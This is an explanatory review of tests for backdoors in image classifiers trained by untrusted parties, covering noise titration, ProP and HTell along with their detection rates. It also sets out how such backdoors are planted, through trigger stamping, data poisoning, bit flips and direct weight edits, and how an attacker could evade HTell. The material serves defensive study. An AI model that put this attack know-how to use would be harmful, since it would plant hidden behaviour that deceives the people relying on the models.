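# Testing neural networks trained by untrusted parties for backdoors and tampering, using probe inputs and output statistics

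## Why a model trained by someone else needs its own test

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by an attacker. On all other inputs, the network works as its owner expects. The risk falls mainly on people who use networks they did not train. Few organisations own the hardware needed to train a large network, so many send the job to a cloud provider or contractor, and others download a finished model from a public repository. They receive a file of weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes, and it is hard to tell from those numbers how the network was trained. One family of tests therefore examines the finished model's behaviour on probe inputs, which are generated for the test (random noise, for instance, or an image built by optimisation) and not meant as real examples. The tester checks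 whether the answers concentrate on one class or have higher confidence than they should.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described an exchange between client and trainer that later work has largely kept. The client sends a training set and a description of the network, including the number and size of its layers and the activation function between them. The trainer sends back weights. Because the client does not fully trust the trainer, it withholds some labelled examples and accepts the model only if accuracy on them reaches an agreed target. The trainer must meet that target and follow the agreed design, but is otherwise free to add examples to the data, change the learning rate or write the weights by hand.

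Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that much of the literature on defences assumes a weaker attacker, one who can tamper only with the dataset. Much of the usual protection doesn't work against a dishonest trainer. Screening the training data achieves little when the trainer may have used different data, and a training algorithm with a built-in robustness guarantee protects a client only if the trainer runs it. Cryptographic methods could in principle force the trainer to run the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but Jia and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding at present.

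The model repository Hugging Face has introduced model signing and automated scanning, but according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), adoption remains limited and no standard integrity check exists across platforms. Even a valid signature shows only that the file has not changed since the publisher signed it, so it does not rule out a backdoor that the publisher planted.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report on TrojAI, a multi-year programme at IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They know of no hidden triggers in real-world use, and trials of the programme's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. They caution that this does not guarantee safety, which seems right, since a backdoor causes no incident to record until someone activates it.

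### What a classifier computes

Most of the measured trials concern image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, divide such a network into a backbone and a head. The backbone, which is most of the network, turns a picture into a latent vector *h*, a list of internal feature values. The head, meaning the last layer or last few layers, turns *h* into one raw score per class, the logit. When the head is a single linear layer, the logit of class *i* is

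z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where w_i is the list of weights belonging to class *i* and b_i is a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the largest probability is the network's answer, and that probability is its confidence. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The probabilities add up to one for any input, so a classifier of cats, dogs and horses will choose one of those three labels and report a confidence even when the image is static. Probing with noise depends on this.

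### Triggers and target classes

The pattern that activates a backdoor is its trigger, and the usual textbook example is a small white square in the corner of the picture. Gu and colleagues themselves used a bright pixel or a small group of bright pixels on handwritten digits, and a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on traffic signs. The white square became the common form in later work on their attack. Yu and colleagues write the stamping of a trigger as

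x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where *x* is the picture, *p* the pattern, *m* a mask that equals 1 where the trigger sits and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to a share of the training images and changes their labels to the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive. The model is then trained as usual on the mixture. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, did this with a white square that covered about 1% of the picture, on 10% to 20% of the images. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output, was 99.9% on handwritten digits and 97.4% on traffic signs.

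*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines this rate as the probability that a stamped picture receives the target label, measured over the whole test set. A clean model with ten equally common classes therefore scores about 10%, because a tenth of the pictures already belong to the target class.

An all-to-one backdoor sends triggered inputs from every class to a single target class, while an all-to-all backdoor gives each class its own wrong label. Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to label a triggered 3 as a 4, a triggered 4 as a 5 and so on, and it did so for more than 99% of triggered digits. With ten target classes, a tester has less reason to expect probe outputs to cluster on one class. An attacker can also make the trigger work on only one source class. For TrojAI, Reese and colleagues built such models by also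 stamping the trigger on pictures from other classes and leaving those labels correct, so that the network would associate the trigger with the intended source class.

The term "clean-label" describes how the attacker poisons the data, not which output the trigger causes. In the recipe above, a stamped stop sign may carry the label "speed limit", which someone inspecting the dataset could notice. A clean-label attacker leaves every label correct and alters the images so that training still links the trigger to the target class. This helps hide the poisoning from people who inspect the training data, but a client who receives only the weights never sees the labels. The resulting backdoor can be all-to-one like any other.

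### Where corruption can enter

A model can contain a backdoor even if its trainer is honest. In one scenario in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face and the victim unknowingly trains on it. A contractor who uses such a dataset will return a backdoored model in good faith. Training software carries the same risk. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes how malicious code in open-source reinforcement learning libraries puts a backdoor into the models that other people build with them. The code might, for example, alter the loss, the error score that training reduces.

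Someone who has the finished model file can edit the weights directly instead of training them. Yu and colleagues cite an attack that does this to a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds, while one recent detector needs more than five hours to examine a model of that size. Reese and colleagues think changes to the network's design are easier to spot, because the buyer can compare the delivered design with the published one.

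An attacker can also corrupt a model after delivery. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flipped bits of the weights in memory on three commodity memory chips. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) replaced a few weights inside the processor while the model file stayed unchanged. A test of the delivered file alone will miss both attacks.

### Why an accuracy test is not enough

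The natural acceptance test, measuring accuracy on held-back examples as the client in *BadNets* does, fails to detect a backdoor because none of those examples contains the trigger.

A network with a backdoor can be almost as accurate on ordinary inputs as a clean one. *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware* (Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney, 2020) reports results for two WideResNets, a standard design for image recognition, trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The clean network reached 95.46% accuracy. The other had a backdoor designed to make it assign pictures containing a 3×3 patch to class 3. It reached 95.19% accuracy, and the attack succeeded on 99.8% of pictures with the patch.

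The gap in accuracy is 0.27 percentage points, or 27 pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000. On a test set of that size, the standard error of an accuracy near 95% is about 0.2 points, and two honest training runs rarely reach the same accuracy anyway. In practice, the client also has no clean version of the model to compare with, so it can only check the 95.19% against the accuracy its contract requires, say, 95%.

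A backdoored network sometimes scores higher than a clean one. One that Erichson and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, scored 80.85%, against 80.17% for its clean counterpart. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 backdoors that make a network misread one digit as another, and the error on clean digits never rose by more than 0.17 points. The largest drop in accuracy in the main trials by Wang and colleagues was 2.62 points, in a face-recognition model. A drop of that size might worry a client who had a clean model to compare it with, but most clients don't have one.

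A tester who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor by adding triggered pictures to the test set. But the tester does not know the trigger's size or position, or even that it is a patch. A 3×3 patch in full colour alone has 256²⁷ possible settings, or roughly 10⁶⁵. The tester may not need to find the exact trigger, though, because Wang and colleagues found patterns that looked quite different from the original trigger and activated the same backdoor.

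### What the tester may hold

Which tests are open to a client depends on what it has besides the suspect model's answers.

| The tester holds | What this makes possible | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending inputs and reading labels, usually with confidences | Noise images, with a measure of how confident the answers are and where they gather |
| The weights | Computing gradients; feeding vectors straight into the head; examining the weights themselves | Random latent vectors; a search for the input each class responds to most |
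| Some clean data | Seeing how small a change moves real images into another class | Trigger reconstruction, the search by optimisation for a pattern that would act as a trigger |
| Other clean models | Seeing how much a test statistic varies among honest models | Thresholds fitted to known models; with backdoored examples as well, probes learned from the collection |
| A known-good copy | Knowing what the answer to any input should be | Direct comparison of the two models' outputs |

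A client who outsourced the training usually has the training set, which is more than researchers assume in the literature on "data-free" testing. Someone who downloaded a model has the weights and perhaps a public validation set. A customer who reaches a model through a provider's interface can only query it. Noise tests suit this last case fairly well. Erichson and colleagues got nearly the same scores from pure noise as from noise added to real pictures, so their method needs only the model's confidences and no data.

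A client rarely has a known-good copy of the model, because a client who had one would seldom need an outside trainer. Jia and colleagues avoid the need for one by having several providers run parts of the same job and comparing their results.

A test described as "data-free" can also depend on other models. The test that Yu and colleagues propose uses no images or gradients, but they set its threshold and other settings using 85 clean and 485 backdoored models that they had trained for the purpose. A client with an unusual network design would have to train a similar set of models or borrow settings from a different design. More access gives a client more tests to choose from but doesn't guarantee success, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test.

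Whatever access the tester has, the test produces a number, and the tester flags the model if that number passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. In Yu and colleagues' main trial, their test flagged 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and 9 of 426 clean ones (2.11%). Both rates are needed to judge a test, because one that flags every model has a true positive rate of 100%. When Yu and colleagues ran a competing detector, BARBIE, on a smaller collection, it flagged 87.85% of the backdoored models but also 137 of the 232 clean ones.

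False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, and Reese and colleagues trace some of them to the models themselves. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes behaves much like one with a backdoor. Networks also learn shortcuts from honest training. If the cows in the training pictures always stand on grass, the network may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that link without planting a backdoor.

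## Feeding the model random noise and watching its confidence

The simplest probe input is an image of random noise. In 2020 Erichson and colleagues introduced a backdoor test that uses such images. They called it titration analysis, after the chemical method of adding a reagent drop by drop until a solution changes colour. The tester feeds the network noise images, increases the noise strength step by step, and looks for the strength at which the network begins to classify the images with near certainty, even though they contain no object to recognise. Erichson and colleagues found that networks with a backdoor are more sensitive to noise than clean ones and respond to it in a characteristic way.

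### The titration curve

The test has two settings. The noise strength σ is the standard deviation of the pixel values, and the cut-off γ is the confidence above which an answer counts as near certain. For a given σ, the tester does the following:

1. Draw N noise images η_1, …, η_N, in which every pixel value is an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Multiply each image by σ and run it through the network.
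3. Take the largest softmax probability for each image and count how many of these exceed γ.

The titration score is that count as a percentage:

T(σ, γ) = (100 / N) · #{ n : max_i p_i(σ·η_n) > γ }

Here #{…} means the number of images that meet the condition, and p_i is the probability of class *i*. Repeating the procedure over a range of noise strengths σ and plotting the score against σ gives the titration curve. A tester who has real images can add the noise to them instead.

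A cut-off such as 0.95 or 0.99 is strict. In a ten-class network whose other nine logits are equal, the top logit must exceed them by about 5.1 to reach a confidence of 0.95, and by about 6.8 to reach 0.99. The computation is fast because each noise image needs one pass through the network and no gradients. Erichson and colleagues say it takes seconds, compared with hours for the detectors that existed then.

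### Why the target class acts as a sink

As the noise grows, a backdoored network tends to send more and more of its answers to the target class, which works as a sink. The likely reason is that a trigger has to win against everything else in the picture. Yu and colleagues write this requirement out for a network with a linear head. Let *h* be the latent vector of an ordinary picture of class *j*, and δ the change that the trigger makes to it. The target class *t* beats class *j* by a margin Δ if

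(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > Δ

The first term reflects the ordinary content of the picture. In an accurate network it usually counts heavily against *t*, because the picture shows class *j*, and the other terms have to outweigh it. In an all-to-one backdoor they must do so for nearly every picture of every other class. Training can achieve this by lengthening w_t, raising b_t, or making the backbone react to the trigger with a larger δ. Each of these changes tends to widen the range of inputs assigned to class *t*, so random inputs are more likely to fall inside it.

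However, the range doesn't have to widen, because a network could in principle learn to react only to the exact trigger. The odd-looking substitute triggers that Wang and colleagues found suggest that networks usually learn a looser pattern, though how loose presumably varies from one network to the next.

The sink does not show up in the usual theory of small disturbances. For weak noise, one can replace the network by its linear approximation around a picture *x*:

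z_i(x + σ·η) ≈ z_i(x) + σ ∇z_i(x) · η

where ∇z_i(x) is the gradient, the list of rates at which logit *i* changes with each pixel. Under this approximation, noise changes the target's lead over class *j* by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖∇z_t(x) − ∇z_j(x)‖. The noise is as likely to push the answer away from the target class as towards it, so no class can act as a sink. The gradients also describe the network near ordinary pictures, where the attacker has taken care that it behaves like a clean one.

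Strong noise breaks the approximation. Most image networks use the ReLU activation function, which passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero. If the input to a ReLU is normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation *s*, its average output is s/√(2π), or about 0.4*s*. The layer's output therefore has a positive average, which grows with the image noise level σ. This shifts the input to later layers in much the same way for every noise image, and as σ rises, the class that their weights favour under this shift scores higher relative to the others. In a backdoored network, the weights that serve the trigger probably give the target class an advantage here. But a clean network can also favour one class under strong noise, for the same reason.

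### Reading a titration score

To tell from the curve whether a network is backdoored, the tester needs a noise strength at which backdoored and clean networks score differently, and a threshold between their scores. A client with only one suspect network can't determine either from that network's curve.

Random variation in the noise images adds little error to a score. With 1,000 images, the standard error is at most about 1.6 points, and more images would shrink it further. Variation among clean networks at the same σ matters more, because a threshold is useful only if honestly trained networks rarely exceed it.

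A threshold that works for simple triggers may also fail for others. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that most evaluations used simple, visible patches. More than 73% of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. When Abad and colleagues tested a selection of defences on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, performance dropped substantially.

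### How confident clean networks are about noise

There is a theoretical reason to expect high scores from clean networks too, once the noise is strong enough. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number α brings an ordinary ReLU network arbitrarily close to full confidence. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As α grows, the input moves outwards in a straight line and eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the lead of the class with the highest rate keeps growing and its softmax probability approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical linear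 parts in the same region, and normal training is very unlikely to produce such a match.

A clean network's titration curve must therefore also climb towards 100 eventually, unless the tester clips the noise to the range of valid pixel values. Titration can distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones only in a window of σ where the backdoored curve has risen and the clean one has not. Hein and colleagues measured how four normally trained clean networks respond to noise, and their results suggest that where this window falls varies a good deal.

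| Training data | Mean confidence on smoothed noise | Median α needed for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 46.3% | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 72.0% | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.4% | 9.9 | 99.8% |

For the third column, they took noise images with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and searched for the smallest α that brought the network to 99.9% confidence. For the last column, they cut every value above 1 back to 1 to make the image valid again. At α = 8.1, this changes about 88% of the values, so the image is mostly white with coloured specks. A clean CIFAR-10 network nearly always classifies it with high confidence.

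These figures do not convert directly into titration scores, because Hein and colleagues used noise that is always positive, while titration noise is centred on zero, and the two groups may have scaled their inputs differently. Still, the required α ranges from 1.5 to 28.1 across four clean networks, so a σ that separates clean from backdoored networks on one dataset could flag every clean network on another.

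Confidence on noise also depends on training choices unrelated to backdoors. In another experiment, Hein and colleagues mixed noise images into the training data and penalised the network for confidence on them. On CIFAR-10, mean confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest value possible with ten classes, while test error stayed at 8.87%. An honest contractor might train this way to make a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs, but a dishonest one could do the same, so a flat titration curve is weak evidence that a network is clean.

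### Which class receives the answers

The titration score depends on the network's confidence but not on the label it predicts, so a network that confidently labels all static "truck" gets the same score as an equally confident one that spreads its answers over ten classes. The tester can also record the labels, and Erichson and colleagues found that a backdoored network's response to noise reveals its target class. But predictions concentrated in one class do not prove that there is a backdoor, because this happens in clean networks too.

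Dai (2020), in *What do CNN neurons learn*, describes a clean ten-class CIFAR-10 network that labelled nearly all random-noise images "bird". A clean network trained only on cats and dogs labelled every noise image a cat, and one trained on planes and dogs labelled 99.7% of them planes. Dai concluded that the preference probably comes from the dataset, because it survived retraining from new random weights and a change of architecture. Dai had first suspected the constant b_i in the last layer, since an image without recognisable features might default to the class with the largest constant, but "bird" did not have the largest. If the dataset is the cause, a client who expected a clean CIFAR-10 network to spread its labels for noise evenly over the ten classes would repeatedly suspect clean networks of having a backdoor with the target "bird".

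Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, saw the same thing in other clean networks. A digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy labeled most of a million noise images as an 8. They also fed a million images to each of seven public networks trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Three of the networks assigned every image to just one or two classes. These images were noise with faint structure, and much smaller than the pictures the networks were trained on, which may account for part of the result.

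Borji and Lin used the labels that titration ignores. They sorted the noise images by the class the network gave them and averaged each group, which shows the parts of the picture that count towards that class. They then poisoned a digit classifier by putting a 3×3 cross in the top-left corner of half of the zeros and labelling those images as ones. The averages from the poisoned network showed a strong spot where the cross had been. The method also located a patch on the digit 8 and another on CIFAR-10 birds. It takes far more noise images than a titration curve, and because it looks for a fixed spot, it seems unlikely to work for a trigger that moves or covers the whole picture. But a spot in one corner is more specific evidence than a high score, because honest training rarely makes a network sensitive to one corner.

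### ProP: noise inside the network

Ren and Li (2024), in *ProP*, moved the noise from the picture into the network, and they count labels where titration counts confident answers. ProP is short for propagation perturbation. The tester adds random noise to the output of the activation function in each layer:

a^(l) = φ(W^(l) a^(l−1) + b^(l)) + ε^(l)

where a^(l) is the output of layer *l*, W^(l) and b^(l) are the layer's weights and constants, φ is the activation function and ε^(l) is the noise. This requires control over the network's internal computation, so ProP is closed to a customer who can only send queries. The tester runs many random inputs through the disturbed network and records P(k), the share of runs in which class *k* comes out on top.

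Ren and Li found that this distribution stops changing once the variance of the noise reaches 4, and they used a variance of 10,000 to be safe. At that point it no longer depends on the input either, so photographs give the same result as static, as one would expect when the noise overwhelms the picture. The distribution is then a property of the weights, and Ren and Li compare it to a fingerprint. Yu and colleagues later extended the idea by feeding noise directly to the head.

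To turn the distribution into one number, Ren and Li define a benign score:

β = (1 − p_max) · s_rest / s_all

Here p_max is the largest share, s_all is the standard deviation of all the shares, and s_rest is the standard deviation of all the shares except the largest. If a ten-class network divides its answers into shares of 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 7, 5, 3, 1 and 1%, then s_all is 0.088, s_rest is 0.061 and β is 0.48. If one class gets 99% of the answers and another gets 1%, β is about 0.0001.

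Ren and Li describe β as running from 0, when one class receives every answer, to 1, when the answers are perfectly even across classes. But β is undefined for a perfectly even distribution, because both standard deviations in the ratio are zero. β is also 0 for a network that gives 19% of its answers to one class and exactly 9% to each of the other nine, because s_rest is zero, as it is for a network with a complete sink. Real counts are seldom so regular, but p_max alone might have been a safer statistic.

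Ren and Li tested five attacks, including Gu and colleagues' patch attack, one that blends a faint pattern into the picture, and one that computes a different trigger for each input. The clean networks had average scores of 0.576 on CIFAR-10, 0.483 on traffic signs and 0.305 on CIFAR-100. On the same datasets, the backdoored networks averaged at most 0.005, 0.024 and 0.099. With a threshold set empirically, ProP classified every model correctly.

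The triggers in these trials are fairly varied, and each average covers ten separately trained models. The CIFAR-10 result is also relevant to the "bird" problem. With ten classes, an average β of 0.576 implies that the most common class received, on average, no more than about 45% of the predictions, whereas Dai's clean networks assigned nearly all of theirs to one class. Clean networks may therefore be less prone to favor one class when noise is added to every layer than when they are given noise images, though nobody seems to have tried both kinds of noise on the same networks.

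ProP works poorly on small networks. Ren and Li planted the patch backdoor in four traffic-sign classifiers of different depths. The score was 0.003 with nine convolutional layers (layers that scan the picture for local patterns), 0.015 with eight, 0.066 with seven and 0.253 with six. The last score is not far below the 0.305 of the clean CIFAR-100 networks. Ren and Li conclude that the score is reliable only for large enough networks. They do not give scores for clean networks of the same four sizes, so a client with a small network has no baseline for comparison.

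The perfect detection rate also calls for some caution. Ren and Li report averages over ten models without the spread, and they give a single success rate without a separate false positive rate. Each backdoor had a single target class, so the results don't show whether ProP would catch an all-to-all backdoor. None of the trials included an attacker who knew about the test.

Ren and Li compare ProP's 100% with average accuracies of 97.06% for Neural Cleanse, the trigger-reconstruction method of Wang and colleagues, and 97.22% for *BAN* (2024), which optimises noise on individual neurons to activate a backdoor. These averages depend heavily on which attacks and models are tested. When Yu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 1,350 backdoored models with a wider mix of attacks, it flagged 47.19% of them.

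No one appears to have independently retested titration or ProP. In 2026, Yu and colleagues compared their own test with seven earlier detectors, but included neither method. They did compare counting labels with averaging confidences on the same probes. Using the share of answers per class, as ProP does, flagged 96.49% of backdoored models and 4.9% of clean ones, while using the average confidence per class flagged 98.99% and 5.2%. They fed their probes in at the head, so this small difference may not hold for noise images or for noise in every layer.

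## Feeding random vectors into the last layers and measuring class concentration

In Ren and Li's test, noise passes through every layer before the head. Yu and colleagues propose HTell, which skips those layers. The tester splits the network where the backbone meets the head, feeds random latent vectors into the head, and measures how strongly the predictions concentrate on one class. The head is small, often a single linear layer, so the test takes milliseconds, and one pass covers all classes. The tester needs a copy of the model, so customers who can only send queries can't use HTell.

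### The procedure

The probes should resemble the latent vectors that the head normally receives, but a tester without data has no examples of those. HTell gets a rough idea of them from noise images:

1. Generate 32 images with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, pass them through the backbone, and record the range of the latent values.
2. If none of the values is negative, as in a backbone that ends in ReLU, draw every entry of each probe evenly from 0 to 1. If the values have both signs, draw the entries from a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ of at least a third of the largest absolute value.
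3. Pass N probes through the head and apply softmax.
4. Compute one statistic for each class, usually its average confidence.
5. Flag the model if the largest of these exceeds the threshold, and name that class as the suspected target.

The rule for σ works because a normal variable falls within three standard deviations of its mean 99.7% of the time. If the largest absolute latent value is 4.5, σ must be at least 1.5 for the probes to cover the range of values the noise images produced. Yu and colleagues make an exception for SqueezeNet, a compact network whose head averages over the whole image. Averaging would smooth out uniform probes, so they use normal probes even though the latent values are never negative.

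The threshold can be quite close to an even split. In a trial on ten classes of house numbers, Yu and colleagues flagged a model when its average confidence in any class exceeded 0.179, where an even split would give 0.1. For 43 classes of traffic signs, the threshold was 0.081, against an even split of 0.023. They fitted these thresholds to models they had trained themselves.

### Why the target class takes up more of the latent space

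A trigger changes the latent vector by δ, and in a linear head this adds w_t · δ to the logit of the target class *t*. Yu and colleagues write this term as

w_t · δ = ‖w_t‖ ‖δ‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two vectors. Earlier studies found that triggers tend to move the latent vector at right angles to ordinary features, so cos φ is near zero when training starts and the trigger gains the target class little. Besides lengthening w_t or raising b_t, training can make the attack work by turning w_t towards δ.

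These changes also affect vectors that contain no trigger. Class *t* beats class *j* on a latent vector *h* whenever (w_t − w_j) · h + b_t − b_j is positive. Suppose the entries of *h* are independent random numbers with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. With hundreds of entries the expression is roughly normally distributed, so

P(t beats j) ≈ Φ( [ m · Σ_k (w_tk − w_jk) + b_t − b_j ] / ( s ‖w_t − w_j‖ ) )

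where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *k* runs over the entries.

For uniform probes, *m* is 0.5 and *s* is about 0.29, and a small shift in the weights has a large effect. Suppose a head reads 512 features, its weights have a typical size of 0.05, and the average weight of class *t* is 0.005 higher than that of class *j*. The numerator is then 1.28 and the denominator about 0.46, so class *t* scores higher than class *j* on 99.7% of probes.

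For normal probes, *m* is 0, so the sum of the weights has no effect. A higher b_t still favors the target class, but less as σ grows. A longer w_t makes the target logit vary from far above the others to far below them. If the constants are equal, the target class can then have the highest logit on up to half of the probes, compared with a tenth in an even ten-class head.

Yu and colleagues checked the idea on networks with eight kinds of backdoor. Random probes produced much higher logits for the target class than ordinary pictures of other classes did, and about as high as pictures with the trigger. Reese and colleagues give a similar explanation for the TrojAI models, which is that the model has to assign a much wider range of features to the target class than to any other class.

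Tests on whole pictures give similar results, with exceptions. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) took three clean pictures at a time, laid a plane through them in the space of all images, and recorded the network's label at 10,000 points on that plane. In backdoored networks, the areas around the three pictures shrank and the target label surrounded them, covering up to 80% or 90% of the plane. But with WaNet, an attack that warps the picture slightly, the areas around the clean pictures grew. One of the paper's two measures completely failed to detect an attack that blends a faint pattern into the picture. HTell's main trial included both attacks.

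### Clean heads that favour one class

HTell works only if clean heads assign random probes fairly evenly across classes. There is some reason to expect this, because well-trained classifiers tend towards a regular arrangement called neural collapse. In this arrangement, the latent vectors of each class gather around a common centre, the class's weight vector points towards that centre, and all the weight vectors have the same length and the same angles between them, so no class has an obvious advantage. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) reports that backdoors disturb this arrangement. In its experiments, every backdoored model scored worse than clean models on at least one measure of regularity.

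Uneven training data can disturb it too. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) explains that the angles between weight vectors then vary with the number of examples in each class. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) reports that ordinary training gives common classes much longer weight vectors. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) lists both imbalance and backdoors as causes of a bias towards one class. If a client's data contain ten times as many pictures of one class as of the others, an honestly trained network will probably favour that class on random probes.

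Balanced data do not remove the problem entirely. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) points out that a class with unusually strong features of its own can produce a large detection statistic in a clean model. In a backdoored model, the statistic for such a class can be comparable to that of the real target class.

The traffic-sign dataset GTSRB is a partial test because its classes are uneven in size, ranging from 210 to 2,250 training pictures. HTell flagged only 3 of 175 clean networks trained on it. However, Yu and colleagues had fitted HTell's settings to networks trained by the same recipe, and a client with a differently skewed dataset would need to do the same.

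### Four ways to measure concentration

Yu and colleagues compare four statistics. Average confidence is the mean softmax probability of a class over all probes. The probability norm is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The share of predictions, which Ren and Li also use, is the fraction of probes for which the class ranks first. The maximum logit is the highest raw score the class receives on any probe.

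For example, a head with two features and three classes might have the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) and no bias terms. The tester feeds it the probes (0.2, 0.8), (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9). For the first probe, the logits are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, which softmax turns into confidences of 0.24, 0.44 and 0.32. Over the four probes, the average confidences are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.33, almost even across the classes.

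Now suppose a backdoor changes the weights of class three to (1.5, 1.5). The first probe gives this class a logit of 1.5 and a probability of 0.57, and the last probe gives it 2.7 and 0.75. Its average confidence rises to 0.61, while the other two classes fall to 0.19 each. With a threshold of 0.5, the tester would flag the changed head and name class three.

The table gives all four statistics for class three in this example, followed by the rates that Yu and colleagues measured on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models.

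| Statistic for class *i* | Formula | Original head | Changed head | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | (1/N) Σ_n p_{n,i} | 0.33 | 0.61 | 98.99% | 5.2% |
| Probability norm | √(Σ_n p_{n,i}²) | 0.66 | 1.24 | 98.47% | 2.1% |
| Share of predictions | (1/N) · #{ n : class *i* comes first } | 0 of 4, with two ties | 4 of 4 | 96.49% | 4.9% |
| Maximum logit | max_n z_{n,i} | 0.9 | 2.7 | 83.71% | 13.0% |

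The maximum logit performs worst. It depends on a single extreme probe and ignores the other classes' logits for that probe, so a head with large logits for every class looks suspicious. On handwritten digits, it flagged 9 of 20 clean networks. The overall false positive rate of 13.0% seems to be a misprint, because the rates for the four datasets correspond to 22 false positives among the 426 clean models, or 5.2%.

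The share of predictions for each class loses information because it counts a low-confidence prediction as much as a high-confidence one. On CIFAR-10, this measure detected 89.29% of the backdoored models, while average confidence detected 97.29%.

For the same average confidence, a class has a larger norm when its confidence varies more across probes, because the squared norm equals the number of probes times the sum of the squared mean and the variance. Over 100 probes, a class with a constant probability of 0.3 has a norm of 3.0. A class with a probability of 1 on 30 probes and 0 on the rest has the same average but a norm of 5.5. A backdoor that responds only to certain directions in the latent space would produce the second pattern.

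In the main trial, Yu and colleagues used the norm for PreActResNet18, a variant of a common image network, and average confidence for most other designs. This mixed rule flagged 4 of 147 clean CIFAR-10 networks, while average confidence alone flagged 16. The norm alone would have done nearly as well as the mixed rule overall, with the same number of false alarms and about 27 more missed backdoors among the 4,850. Using only the norm also means the tester doesn't have to choose a statistic for each design. But the norm grows with the number of probes, so the tester has to keep that number fixed.

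### What HTell caught

The main trial covered 12 network designs and many kinds of triggers, including visible patches, faint blended patterns and patterns computed separately for each picture. A model counts as a true positive for HTell only if the test also identified the correct target class.

| Dataset | Classes | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
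| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 682 of 700 | 4 of 147 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 2,988 of 3,010 | 3 of 175 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 1,113 of 1,120 | 2 of 84 |
| Total | | 4,803 of 4,850 (99.03%) | 9 of 426 (2.11%) |

The test took 12.69 milliseconds per model on a graphics card. In a smaller trial of 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, it averaged 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer.

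Most of these backdoors came from training sets in which 10% of the images were poisoned, and lower poisoning rates leave a weaker signal. In a separate test on three sizes of ResNet, HTell detected all 48 backdoored models at a poisoning rate of 10%, 46 of 48 at 5%, and 43 of 48 at 1%. It wrongly flagged one of 60 clean models.

Yu and colleagues also tested HTell on two attacks that make backdoors harder to separate from ordinary behaviour. One, LOTUS, divides the images into groups and gives each group its own trigger. HTell detected the backdoor and identified the correct target in 87 of 88 backdoored models, and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones. It does far worse against an attacker who knows the test and keeps the head of a clean network unchanged.

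Some attacks plant a backdoor without training the network on poisoned data. Two bit-flip attacks change individual bits of the stored weights, usually in the last layer, where planting a backdoor takes the fewest flips. HTell also tests the last layer, and it caught 39 of 40 models backdoored this way and flagged none of 20 clean ones. Another attack, DFBA, directly edits weights along a path from the input layer to the output layer, which takes about 11 milliseconds for networks of this size. HTell found all 64 of the resulting backdoors in about 2 to 4 milliseconds each, with no false alarms among 64 clean networks. Because the test is so fast, an owner could repeat it on a model already in use, for example to look for bits flipped in memory after delivery.

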